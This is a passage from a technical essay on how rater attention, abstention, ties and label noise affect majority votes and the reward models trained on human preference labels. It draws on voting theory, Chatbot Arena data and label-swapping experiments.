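where $q_i$ is that person's chance of being right, and $v_+$ and $v_-$ are the shares of the electorate who vote for the better and the worse option. If accuracy is spread evenly from 50% to 100%, the cutoff works out at about 71%. Roughly 59% of people vote, including some whose accuracy is below the average of 75%. McMurray gives 50–60% as the turnout in simple examples.

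McMurray also proves that this turnout is the best possible. Excluding moderately informed voters would lose too much information, and forcing everyone to vote would give the weakest opinions the same weight as the strongest. A rating form without a neutral option, such as the scale NVIDIA used for HelpSteer3, is a kind of compulsory voting. It works well when raters nearly always know something, but it makes the majority vote less accurate when many of them know nothing.

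Telling raters to skip a pair unless they have read both answers can therefore make the majority less accurate. In the first table above, a majority of five is right 83.7% of the time if skimmers vote on separate impressions, compared with 77.3% if they abstain. But McMurray's result holds only if errors are independent and people know how accurate they are. Skimmers who all go by length would each correctly estimate their own accuracy at 65%, but their votes would still do more harm than good because they would make the same errors.

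### When reading costs effort and abstaining does not

In McMurray's model, people get their information without effort. In *Group Wisdom at a Price*, Michelini, Haret and Grossi (2022) study groups in which every vote is informed and takes effort, while abstaining takes none. Everyone values a correct result, and each person votes only if doing so raises the group's accuracy enough to justify the effort.

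An extra vote raises accuracy only if it can break a tie, so the number of voters in equilibrium is always odd. With $q = 0.9$, the first vote adds 40 percentage points to the accuracy of a coin toss, the third adds 7.2, the fifth adds 1.9 and the seventh adds 0.6. If a right result is worth \$50 to each person and reading costs \$0.875 of time, as in the earlier example, a vote must add at least 1.75 points. An equilibrium can therefore have one, three or five voters, but never seven, however many people are available. Accuracy is at most 99.1%, and only 90% if one person reads. Michelini and colleagues conclude that adding people does not necessarily make the group wiser.

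The odd-numbered equilibria require people to know who else is voting. Raters on a large platform usually do not, so a more realistic version has everyone read with the same small probability and abstain otherwise. In a large group with the same stake and cost, about 4.5 people read on average, and the majority is right about 96% of the time. Adding raters does not change this accuracy, because each one then reads slightly less often. If non-readers guess instead of abstaining, the majority of 101 raters is right 86.5% of the time, and larger groups do worse.

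Michelini and colleagues also find that a group can benefit when each person sees only a few neighbours in a network and votes if that would improve the neighbourhood's majority. When the people form a line, every third person votes and the others rely on a neighbour who does. The group's accuracy approaches 100% as the line grows, because the voters make more effort than their true influence justifies. In a star-shaped network, where everyone sees only the person in the centre, that person may be the only voter, however large the group is.

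Meir and Ghalme ask more generally which mistaken beliefs about being pivotal would make the jury theorem hold. Voters in their model differ in how much of a burden voting is. Each votes for the option they favour, or abstains if the burden outweighs what they think their vote is worth. If people believe, correctly, that their influence vanishes in a large group even when the race is tied, only those who find voting no burden at all will vote. The option with more of these supporters then wins, even if most people favour the other.

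This would be the worst outcome for preference labels, because the raters who can choose without effort are mostly skimmers. Careful readers would abstain, and the skimmers' shared prior would determine the label for every pair.

Suppose instead that people think their vote matters whenever the race is close, whatever the size of the group. As one side pulls ahead, people with higher costs stop voting, and when the sides draw level they return. Meir and Ghalme show that the vote can settle near a tie, but a tie in which the better option keeps a small lead. Whether that lead is enough depends on how fast people's sense of influence falls. If they judge it to be $m^{-\alpha}n^{-\beta}$, where $m$ is the margin as a share of the votes and $n$ is the number of voters, the margin settles at roughly $n^{-\beta/\alpha}$. Random variation in the margin is about $n^{-1/2}$. The better option is therefore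 almost certain to win a large vote if $\alpha > 2\beta$, when people respond strongly to the margin, and wins about half the time if $\alpha < 2\beta$. (The paper's text and summary table state the inequality the other way round, but its lemma, its numerical example and its closing discussion all support this version.)

At exactly $\alpha = 2\beta$, the better option keeps a fixed advantage. In Meir and Ghalme's example, 60% of people favour the better option, but only a sixth of those supporters can vote at no cost. It wins about 95% of the time in the favourable equilibrium. In another stable equilibrium, only people who can vote at no cost take part, and the better option loses.

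Raters who label pairs in private can't see the margin, so it can't affect how much effort they make. Users of a public leaderboard see which models are close, and might put in more effort when two of them are nearly level.

### Raters who learn how reliable they are

These arguments all assume that people know how likely they are to be right. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) instead models agents who must estimate this from experience. Each agent has a fixed probability $p_i$ of being right on a random task. In every round before the last, the agent makes a private choice and learns whether it was correct. In the last round, it votes only if it is confident enough that $p_i$ is above one half.

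Karge proves a lower bound on the majority's accuracy. Let $a_i = 2p_i - 1$ be agent $i$'s chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong, and let $d_i$ be the probability that the agent votes in the last round. With $N$ agents and $T$ rounds, the majority is right with probability at least

$$1-e^{-L^2/(2S)}, \qquad L=\sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad S=4N+(T-1)\sum_i a_i^2$$

where $L$ is the lead that the right option can expect in the vote. The bound approaches 1 as $N$ grows, provided that average reliability stays above one half by a fixed amount and that competent agents never become almost certain to abstain.

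Karge's simulations use 20 rounds and a group in which half the agents are right 75% of the time and the other half 35%. With no initial opinion about themselves and a confidence threshold of 50%, agents vote if they got at least 10 of the 19 practice tasks right. About 99% of the better agents and 9% of the worse ones qualify. For a group of 50, this raises the majority's accuracy from about 73% to about 99%. The formula guarantees only 17% for the same group, so it can prove that large groups succeed but isn't useful for predicting how accurate small ones will be. A threshold can also be too strict. At 99% confidence, agents need 15 right answers out of 19, and fewer than half of the better agents reach that score.

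Whether this kind of practice would screen out skimmers depends on how often A is better in the practice pairs. If A is better in 70% of them, a skimmer who always chooses A is right 70% of the time and passes the 10-out-of-19 test about 97% of the time. Such a rater learns from the feedback, accurately, that their choices are usually right, so the developer has encouraged votes that carry no information about the pair. If A and B are each better in half the pairs, half of these skimmers still pass that test by luck, but only 1% pass the strict test, compared with 96% of careful readers with $q = 0.9$.

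Each of Karge's agents is also equally reliable on every task. A rater who reads the practice pairs closely but skims the rest would pass the practice stage and then vote badly.

### Do uninformed people abstain?

The case for an opt-out depends on uninformed raters using it more than informed ones. There is some evidence that uninformed voters abstain more in elections. Houser, Morton and Stratman describe a study of a referendum in Copenhagen, where residents of four of the city's fifteen districts received detailed information about the choice and were more likely to vote than other residents.

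Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2009) tested the theory directly in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*. They randomly chose one of two jars, one with three red and nine white balls and the other with three yellow and nine white. Voters who drew a coloured ball knew which jar it came from, while those who drew a white ball learned nothing. With five voters in such a design, each with a one-in-four chance of being informed, the majority would be right 88% of the time if the uninformed abstained and 72% if they guessed.

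The researchers varied the number of voters, the share of votes committed to one side and the prior probability of each jar. Participants behaved as if they understood the curse and adjusted to it, though not fully and to varying degrees. Turnout, margins and the quality of decisions stayed close to the theory's predictions. The working-paper version of *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* says the results clearly reject the idea that people simply vote for whatever looks best to them individually.

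Other experiments are less encouraging. McMurray cites one by Esponda and Vespa in which people failed to vote strategically even in a very simple setting. In the experiment by Elbittar and colleagues, some people declined to buy a clue and voted on a hunch, even though they could have abstained.

The difference may be how easily people can see their own ignorance. Someone holding a white ball knows that it gives them no information. Someone who declines to buy a clue may do so because they think they already know the answer. Skimmers are more like the person who declines the clue, because they have seen at least the outline of both answers, and a confident tone or familiar style can feel like a reason to choose. Meir and Ghalme similarly separate the curse from the problem they study. Believing that one's vote matters more would not fix the curse, because it comes from what voters believe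 about their own competence.

Raters also have less to gain by abstaining than voters in an election do. In another paper, McMurray contrasts two explanations of why poorly informed citizens stay at home. They may be leaving the decision to people who know more, or they may think that a vote they are unsure about is not worth the trip. The second explanation fits raters poorly, because once a pair is on screen, choosing A and skipping each take one click. If the developer pays only for choices, skipping costs a skimmer money. If the developer pays the same for skips, a rater can get paid without reading or choosing.

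### Hard cases draw fewer ratings

Careful raters may be more likely than others to abstain when a judgement takes work. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) looked for this pattern in Community Notes, a system on the social network X. Volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and a note appears publicly only if people with different political leanings find it helpful. Raters can ignore any note.

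The researchers collected 2,250 posts about vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, all with at least one proposed note. They asked 382 people recruited online how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check. Notes became public on 9.3% of the posts they considered easiest to check and 5.0% of those they considered hardest.

Volunteers wrote just as many notes for hard claims, so a shortage of notes does not explain why those claims were corrected less often. But a post's best note received about 6.5 fewer ratings for each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale. Most of the missing ratings were "helpful" ones. If more people had been rating notes to disagree with them, "not helpful" ratings would have risen, but they did not rise and may have fallen slightly. Hard claims were also more believable, so the system corrected false claims least often where people were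 most likely to accept them. An automated fact-check with a language model found no sign that harder claims were more often true.

Wack and colleagues read this as an unwillingness to make the effort, which fits the data but is not the only explanation. Notes on hard claims contained slightly fewer links, and raters more often said these notes missed key points, so some may have deserved to fail. The measure of difficulty is also noisy, which probably hides part of the true effect. Two people who judged the same post barely agreed on difficulty, with an agreement score of 0.075 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

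The number of ratings may explain only part of the gap. In a separate regression on the log of the number of ratings, the hardest posts drew about 14% fewer ratings than the easiest ($p = 0.054$). Given the paper's estimate of how strongly ratings predict publication, this difference would explain roughly 30% of the drop in the odds of a public note. That estimate could be too high, because a note may attract more ratings once it is public.

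The study counts ratings, so it can't show whether the people who abstained were the careful ones. If careful and careless raters abstained equally often, the remaining ratings would be fewer but no worse. In preference labelling, there is reason to expect careful raters to abstain more, because hard pairs take them extra time but don't slow down skimmers.

To see what this could do to a majority, take a crowd with many more readers than before. On easy pairs, 60% of raters read carefully and everyone votes. The other 40% always choose A. When B is better, a majority of five is right 57.5% of the time, so the careful readers just about prevail. Now let the careful readers skip some of the hard pairs. The turnout condition becomes

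$$0.6\,t_c\,(0.8) > 0.4, \qquad t_c > 0.83$$

so B loses more often than it wins once they skip more than one hard pair in six. If they skip half, the majority of five recruits is right 33% of the time when B is better. If they skip all of them, it is right 4% of the time, and only because the panel is occasionally empty.

Skimmers who guess lower the majority's accuracy less. With the same 60% of raters reading, the majority is right 89% of the time if everyone votes and 74% if the readers abstain on half the pairs. Accuracy falls to 50% only when the readers abstain on every pair.

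With a shared prior, the least reliable labels also show the most agreement. When every careful reader has skipped, the remaining votes are all for A, so a filter that keeps only unanimous pairs would keep them all. The only sign of a problem is then the number of skips. A developer who records that three of five recruits declined to choose can treat a 2–0 result with suspicion, but that warning is lost if only the choices are stored.

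### Skips, ties and "both are bad"

Raters who do not choose between A and B may have quite different reasons. Someone who skips may not have read the answers, or may have read them and found the question beyond their knowledge. Someone who clicks "tie" may have concluded after careful reading that the answers are equally good, or may want to move on. A rater can also judge with great care that "both are bad", which means that neither answer is acceptable but leaves open which is worse.

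*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and click one of four buttons. Visitors cast 1,795,852 votes between May 2023 and August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% of them and "both are bad" 17.0%, so more than a third of votes did not pick a winner. The log contains only comparisons that ended in a vote, so it does not show how many visitors read two answers and left without voting.

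| Response | What the rater may mean | What a developer can do with it | Share of Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | Has not read, or cannot judge | Count it, but not train on it as a comparison | Not in the log |
| "Tie" | Equally good, or no wish to decide | Drop it, or count half a win for each side | 18.7% |
| "Both are bad" | Neither answer is acceptable | Drop it, treat it as a tie, or use it as a verdict on each answer | 17.0% |

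The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for a comparison without a winner, so skips do not directly affect the fitted scores. They still affect the scores indirectly if careful readers skip more often than others, because less careful raters then supply a larger share of the remaining labels.

Developers can exclude ties or count each one as half a win for each side. NVIDIA's team excluded them when training reward models on HelpSteer3. Splitting them pulls the two scores together. Suppose that, out of 100 votes, 43 favour A, 21 favour B, 19 are ties and 17 are "both are bad", which is close to the Arena averages when A is the stronger model. The score gap is 0.72 using only the votes that pick a winner, 0.54 if the ties are split, and 0.45 if the "both are bad" votes are split as well. A stays ahead in each case, so rankings depend little on the choice. Chen and colleagues found that ratings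 computed without ties had a correlation of 0.999 with their main ratings.

Counting a tie as half a vote for each answer makes sense if the rater has read both and thinks them equal. If the rater clicked "tie" to avoid reading, the vote is no evidence that the answers are equal and is better dropped, but the label alone does not show why the rater chose it.

The meaning of "both are bad" also changes over time. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pair of unchanged model versions, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month while the share of ties stayed flat. The rise also appeared among repeat visitors judging the same pair months apart, so a change in who visited the site cannot explain all of it. Chen and colleagues think people came to expect more as other models improved. A developer who uses these votes to decide which answers are acceptable would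 be mixing the standards of different months.

The same data can be used to roughly test whether opting out removes the less careful votes. From January to August 2024, the share of votes that picked a winner fell by about 14 points on unchanged pairs, as more people rejected both answers. The stronger model's share of the remaining votes should have risen by about four points if the missing votes had been guesses, and fallen if most of them had come from careful readers. It did not change (95% interval −1.9 to +1.9 points). People who had already voted at least ten times were also 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the button is mainly used by people who don't know enough to choose. The test is imperfect, since rising standards may have removed different kinds of comparison as well as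 different voters, but it gives no sign that the opt-out left the remaining votes better informed.

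## What a reward model learns from labels made with unequal care

Developers usually train a reward model on raters' choices without recording which choices followed a careful reading. The Bradley–Terry fit then treats every choice as equally careful, so a 60–40 split counts as the same small difference in quality whether the raters studied both answers or glanced at them. Xing works out how this assumption affects the scores when raters read some pairs more carefully than others.

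### Attention as a multiplier

In Xing's model, as before, the log odds of choosing A over B are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the deliberative difference in A's favour, $\beta$ is attention and $\eta$ is the tilt towards A, which Xing calls the default. Attention multiplies the difference but not the default, so the default matters more as attention falls. The standard Bradley–Terry model is the case where $\eta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ for every pair.

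The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the mental effort of getting information. Attention, $\beta$, is one divided by that effort, so it halves if checking takes twice as much effort. The default, $\eta$, depends on how often the rater picks A across all the evidence they might have seen. If that is 80% of the time, $\eta$ is 1.39. Xing derives the formula exactly only for choices made under a fixed state of the evidence, and otherwise uses it as a simplified description.

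The same description fits a group in which some raters read carefully and the rest guess. If careful readers are right 90% of the time, their log odds of choosing the better answer are 2.20. If only one rater in five reads carefully and the rest guess, 58% of raters choose the better answer and the log odds fall to 0.32, as if everyone had read with about 15% of full attention. If the skimmers share a belief instead of guessing, the group also has a default.

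Xing also reanalyses an experiment that measured something close to $\beta$. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew which bar was closer and by how much. The slope linking that difference to the log odds varied sixfold across participants, from 0.45 to 2.70. Xing argues that such variation between people makes attention vary between pairs in pooled data. This would follow if different people labelled different kinds of pairs. If a developer assigns pairs at random, each kind of pair gets much the same mix of raters, and the variation between people matters less.

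### Close pairs and hidden pairs

A pair can be hard to judge because the two answers are close in value, or because the difference between them is easy to miss. For example, two summaries might be similar in quality, with $\Delta = 0.4$, and raters might read both in full, so that $\beta = 1$. In a second pair, one of two medical answers might recommend a dangerous dose near the end, so that $\Delta = 4$, but raters skim and $\beta = 0.1$. The log odds of choosing the better answer are $\beta\Delta = 0.4$ for both pairs, so 60% of raters choose it. If everyone read in full, 98% would choose the safer medical answer, while the summaries would still split 60–40.

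A Bradley–Terry fit gives both pairs a score gap of 0.4. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the next stage of training would ideally use the scores. That stage would multiply each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. With $\tau = 1$, a gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the safer medical answer over the dangerous one by about 1.5. A gap of 4 would have multiplied them by about 55.

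Hidden differences also take many more labels to detect. Suppose there is no default and the only question is whether A is better by $\delta$ or worse by $\delta$. Xing proves that to keep the chance of a wrong verdict at or below $\alpha$, a developer needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

labels, whatever method turns them into a verdict. Halving attention therefore quadruples the minimum, just as halving the careful share quadruples the number of raters when skimmers guess. For the medical pair, the minimum is 21 labels at $\alpha = 0.05$, and a simple majority needs about 67. With full attention, a single label would be right 98% of the time.

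This affects which pairs are worth labelling. Under the standard model, a label is most informative when raters are evenly split, so a developer might send more raters to pairs near 50–50. In Xing's model, a label gives $\beta^2p(1-p)$ of information about the size of $\Delta$, where $p$ is the share who choose A. The two example pairs have the same $p$, but a label on the medical pair gives only a hundredth as much of this information.

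### How right majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Low attention does not change the ranking if it is equally low on every pair and there is no default. The log odds are then $\beta$ times the difference between two deliberative values, so scores equal to $\beta$ times those values fit perfectly. If attention halves on every pair, every gap between scores halves too. In the idealised training stage, also halving the penalty $\tau$ would produce the same final model.

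Uneven attention can change the order in which a reward model ranks answers. In Xing's example, three answers to one prompt have deliberative values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. There are no defaults, but raters attend much more closely to the difference between B and C than to the other differences.

| Pair | Deliberative difference | Attention | Log odds | Raters who choose the better answer |
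|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right on all three pairs. But if raters compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, with scores of 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.4$ in Xing's general version, where the log odds for the three pairs are $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ and $5\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, the scores are about $\frac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ for A and $\frac{10}{3}\varepsilon$ for B.

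Attention could vary like this if B and C were nearly identical except for one wrong sentence in C. Raters would easily spot that difference, but to compare B or C with A, which takes a different approach, they would have to read both responses carefully. The careful-reader model gives nearly the same percentages if careful readers are right 90% of the time, everyone else guesses, and 25% of raters read carefully when A is in the pair and 95% when it is not.

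No set of scores can match all of these log odds. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2.0, A must lead C by 2.4, but A leads C by only 0.4 in the raters' choices. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise, and they predict that 47% of raters will choose A over B, when 60% did.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of why the compromise favours B. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins against the others equals its actual share. A higher score means a higher predicted share, so the scores rank the answers by their average win rate. Voting theorists call this ranking method the Borda count. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, which averages 64%. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, unrestricted score for each answer.

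The same proof shows that a constant share of guessers does not change the ranking. If 80% of raters guess on every pair, all the win rates move towards 50% by the same factor and the averages keep their order. The ranking can change when the share of guessers varies from pair to pair.

The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If nobody had written C, A would come first. If the model had produced three near-copies of C instead of one, B's average win rate would be 76% and A's would still be 60%. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies a particular problem for language models, which often produce the same answer in slightly different words. Collecting more comparisons of A with B favors A, which in this example regains first place once raters judge that pair about 1.4 times as often as each of the others.

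Heavy optimisation can make a model always give the higher-scoring answer, even when the scores differ by only 0.12. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, but a different answer has the best average ranking. A model optimised fully against the fitted scores, with no penalty to limit the optimisation, always gives the answer with the best average ranking.

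### What labels alone cannot settle

A developer who knew how much attention raters paid to each pair and what they chose by default could correct the scores, but the labels alone are not enough to work out either. A 60–40 split in favour of A fits each of the following explanations equally well.

| Explanation | $\Delta$ | $\beta$ | $\eta$ | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better and raters read in full | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
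| A is much better but raters barely look | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The answers are equally good and raters lean towards A | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A is worse and raters lean strongly towards it | −1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Xing proves that for any set of deliberative values and any levels of attention, there are defaults that reproduce the observed choices exactly. Using a larger reward model or collecting more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same data.

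The conclusion is weaker if the developer can rule out defaults. As long as raters pay some attention, the majority then favors the better answer in every pair. Uneven attention hides only how much better that answer is, while an unknown default can also hide which answer is better. Without defaults, the developer in the three-answer example could recover the right order from the winner of each pair.

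A developer cannot detect some rater defaults by checking how well the reward model predicts raters' choices. If raters pay equal attention to every comparison and add a fixed bonus for a familiar format, the scores fit those choices perfectly, even though each score is the sum of quality and any format bonus.

Raters who read carefully can also split 60–40 because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer ones badly. More careful reading would not change anyone's choice, and the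 reward model would still not receive information about who each rater is.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

If a score for each answer explains all the choices, the log odds around any loop must add up to zero. In the three-answer example, going from A to B, from B to C and back to A gives $0.4 + 2.0 - 0.4 = 2.0$, so no set of scores can fit. Researchers call this mismatch cyclic, even though the majority preferences need not form a cycle. Xing looked for such mismatches in votes from Chatbot Arena.

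The data covered 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, which were 31% of comparisons, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing then found the scores that best fit the log odds for each pair, and measured how much of the squared log odds those scores left unexplained.

The unexplained share was 4.2%. Some mismatch always arises by chance, because each pair has a limited number of votes. To estimate how much, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same data. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and exceeded 3.5% in one in twenty, which gives the observed 4.2% a $p$-value of 0.008. The result held when Xing required at least 50 votes per pair ($p = 0.046$) or 200 ($p = 0.008$). Counting each tie as half a win for both models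 weakened it to $p = 0.06$.

A single score per model probably does not explain the votes fully, but it comes close. The best scores leave much less of the squared log odds unexplained in the Arena data than in the three-answer example, where they leave about 31%. No single loop of three models stood out, given how many loops there were to check. A mismatch this small could still reverse the order of two nearly level models, but it is not evidence of widespread reversals.

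Uneven attention is also only one possible cause. If one third of voters rank three models X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X and the rest rank them Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one, even if everyone reads every word. A mix of prompts can have the same effect, for example if X writes the best code, Y the best stories and Z the best translations. Xing acknowledges that pooling across prompts and voters could account for the mismatch. The platform also chose which models to pair, and visitors who judged one pair may have differed from those who judged another.

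Even a perfect fit would not have shown that voters were careful. If all of them paid equally little attention, or favoured longer answers to the same extent on every pair, the log odds would still add up to zero around every loop. A more direct test would be to show the same answers to two groups of raters, give one group more time, and check whether the mismatch is smaller for that group.

### Training on majority labels

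In the three-answer example, the majority is right on every pair, and the error appears only when the fit combines the margins. A natural remedy is to discard the margins by collecting several labels on each pair and training only on the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers already do this, treating the minority's labels as noise.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that a reward model trained on majority labels ranks answers correctly when all the majorities fit a single ranking. The model ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority, which is known as the Copeland rule. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, the model ranks A first, B second and C third. Even when the majorities don't all fit a single ranking, an answer that beats every other comes first.

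Majority voting discards how closely the raters agreed, so a 51–49 split counts as much as a unanimous vote. When every label favors A over B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite, and only a penalty on large scores or an early stop to training keeps it finite. The size of the gap then depends on those choices and the pattern of wins. Losing the size of the split is a serious problem when careful raters disagree and the developer wants to know by how much.

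Xiao and colleagues have a second result, for the common case in which only one person labels each pair. Here too the reward model follows the majorities if they fit a ranking, though each majority is now just one person's choice. They offer this result as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice, and call it largely incidental, since developers use one label per pair to save money. In the three-answer example, single labels put A first 36% of the time, B first 35%, and C first 5%. In the remaining 24%, each answer beats one other and all three scores are equal. When the labels do fit a ranking, the theorem guarantees that the reward model follows them, whether or not they match what most raters would have chosen.

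In practice, a reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, so it averages over majority labels that conflict. Whether majority labels correct the reversal then depends on the number of raters per pair. The table assumes that the same three kinds of answer recur across many prompts, that raters' errors are independent, and that the reward model treats all answers of the same kind alike.

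| Raters per pair | Majority prefers A to B, or A to C | Majority prefers B to C | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88% | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 65% | 96% | 65% | 66% |
| 5 | 68% | 99% | 68% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 100% | 98% | 51% |

With three raters per pair, the reward model still ranks B above A. With five, A moves ahead, but only narrowly.

Real reward models are also limited because they calculate scores from features of the text and can't set each score freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that when scores are a weighted sum of such features, the usual fitting method can contradict majority preferences even if raters compare every pair equally often. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it can even rank an answer below one that every rater considers worse. Xiao and colleagues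 report that training on majority labels restores agreement with the majorities in this setting too, though other desirable properties still fail. Modern reward models are far more flexible neural networks, so these theorems may exaggerate the problem for them.

None of this helps when the majority is wrong. Suppose 25% of raters still read A and B carefully, but the skimmers all believe B is better instead of guessing. Only 22.5% of raters then choose A, and a reward model trained on individual labels puts B ahead by 1.24. With majority votes of five raters, A wins only 8% of the time and B's lead grows to 2.46. Adding more raters makes the reward model favor the skimmers' choice even more strongly, since a majority vote of 101 raters would almost never choose A.

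Reducing votes to a majority label also discards the margin, which might have revealed the problem. In the earlier example of the famous model, only the margin showed which answer was better.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

The theory so far leaves out how bad labels affect a neural network. Wu, who also ran the choice-blindness experiment, tested this by training reward models on HH after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of its 160,800 training pairs. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion). Wu trained each model several times at every swap rate and tested it on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

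Random guesses match careful labels half the time, so flipping a given share of labels has the same effect as replacing twice that share with random guesses. The table gives Wu's results for accuracy, the share of test pairs where the reward model's ranking matches the original label.

| Labels swapped | Equivalent share of coin-toss labels | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
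| 10% | 20% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 |

A reward model's accuracy barely changes until its labels are mostly noise. The margin, which is the average score gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, falls much faster. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halves the margin for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halves it for Gemma. This is equivalent to replacing about 33% and 65% of the labels with coin tosses. Wu concludes that the usual accuracy check misses serious damage.

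A sound reward model should produce a smaller margin in part because the labels have changed. Suppose that 88% of raters prefer one answer, which corresponds to a margin of 2. After 16.3% of the labels are swapped, 76% favour that answer, and the correct margin for the new data is 1.1. The reward model still scores the same answer higher, but by less. A developer could offset much of this reduction by weakening the penalty in the next stage of training.

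Swapping labels changed which answers the reward model preferred, as well as lowering its confidence. With 10% of labels swapped, its preference was the reverse of the original-label model's on 11.3% of the test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from agreeing with the test label to disagreeing, while 5.2% went the other way. With 30% swapped, 20.4% of preferences reversed. Some of these reversals might also appear between two training runs on identical data, and many probably involved answers with nearly equal scores. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped, so the model relied more on length, a surface cue, as the labels became less informative.

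The original HH labels already contained errors, so Wu's percentages exclude an unknown amount of skimming. If 60% of the original labels came from careful reading and the rest were guesses, swapping 16.3% would be like reducing the careful share to 40%, and swapping 32.6% would be like reducing it to 21%. Gemma tolerated more swapping, which suggests that larger reward models may be less affected by label errors, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

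Wu also swapped labels on selected pairs instead of random ones. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal. DeBERTa reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% it reversed when Wu swapped half of all labels at random, which left nothing to learn. When Wu swapped the 30% with the largest margins, it reversed only 23%. Errors on hard pairs therefore seem to do far more harm than errors on easy ones. This is a problem for preference data because skimmers make most of their mistakes where the difference is hard to see.

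But Wu's experiment did not test what happens when raters guess on hard pairs. Wu reversed every label in the hard group, whereas guessers would get half of them right. Reversing them all is more like the effect of a shared belief or a misleading cue that makes every rater choose the worse answer. Guessing on the hardest 30% of pairs would reverse only 15% of all labels, and the labels on those pairs would not consistently favor the worse answer.

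Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether the damage carries over to a model's answers. In this method, a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A small Gemma model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Reward models trained with different amounts of label swapping chose among up to 64 of them, and the reward model trained on the original labels graded the choices. When that uncorrupted model did the choosing, the grade improved by 0.335. The improvement shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and at 50% it was about zero, as if the answers had been picked at random. But the corrupted reward models' own scores kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

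When 50% of labels are swapped, each label is effectively a coin toss, as if raters had read nothing, so the lack of any gain matches theory. The gain of 0.335 probably overstates what good labels achieve, because the uncorrupted reward model in effect both selected the responses and scored them. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, in which a language model trains against the scores for many steps and has more chances to exploit mistakes in them.

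### Training with imperfect automated graders

A September 2026 study seems more reassuring. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained small language models on medical, legal and financial tasks, using another language model as the grader. The grader checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it told the patient to see a doctor, and the result served directly as the reward. Three leading models, too expensive to use during training, later judged both the graders and the trained models.

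Cheap graders did nearly as well as the best ones. Using Gemma 4 26B throughout lowered performance by an average of one percentage point compared with the best grader tested in each setting, and cut the estimated cost of grading by 98.8% relative to the three leading models. The researchers picked that grader after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse. They also cite earlier work on programming tasks, in which randomly reversing up to 20% of pass-or-fail rewards lowered performance by only about one point.

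This agrees with Wu's accuracy figures and with the theory of guessing, since random errors weaken a signal without changing its direction. It is weaker evidence about human preference labels. An automated grader reads every answer in full and judges each new one separately, so independent errors can average out during training, but a reward model learns the mistakes in human labels and repeats them whenever it scores a similar answer. The graders in the study also judged specific criteria instead of choosing between two answers. Because the training compared eight answers to the same prompt, a grader's generosity could have done harm only if it was uneven, for example if it favoured long answers.

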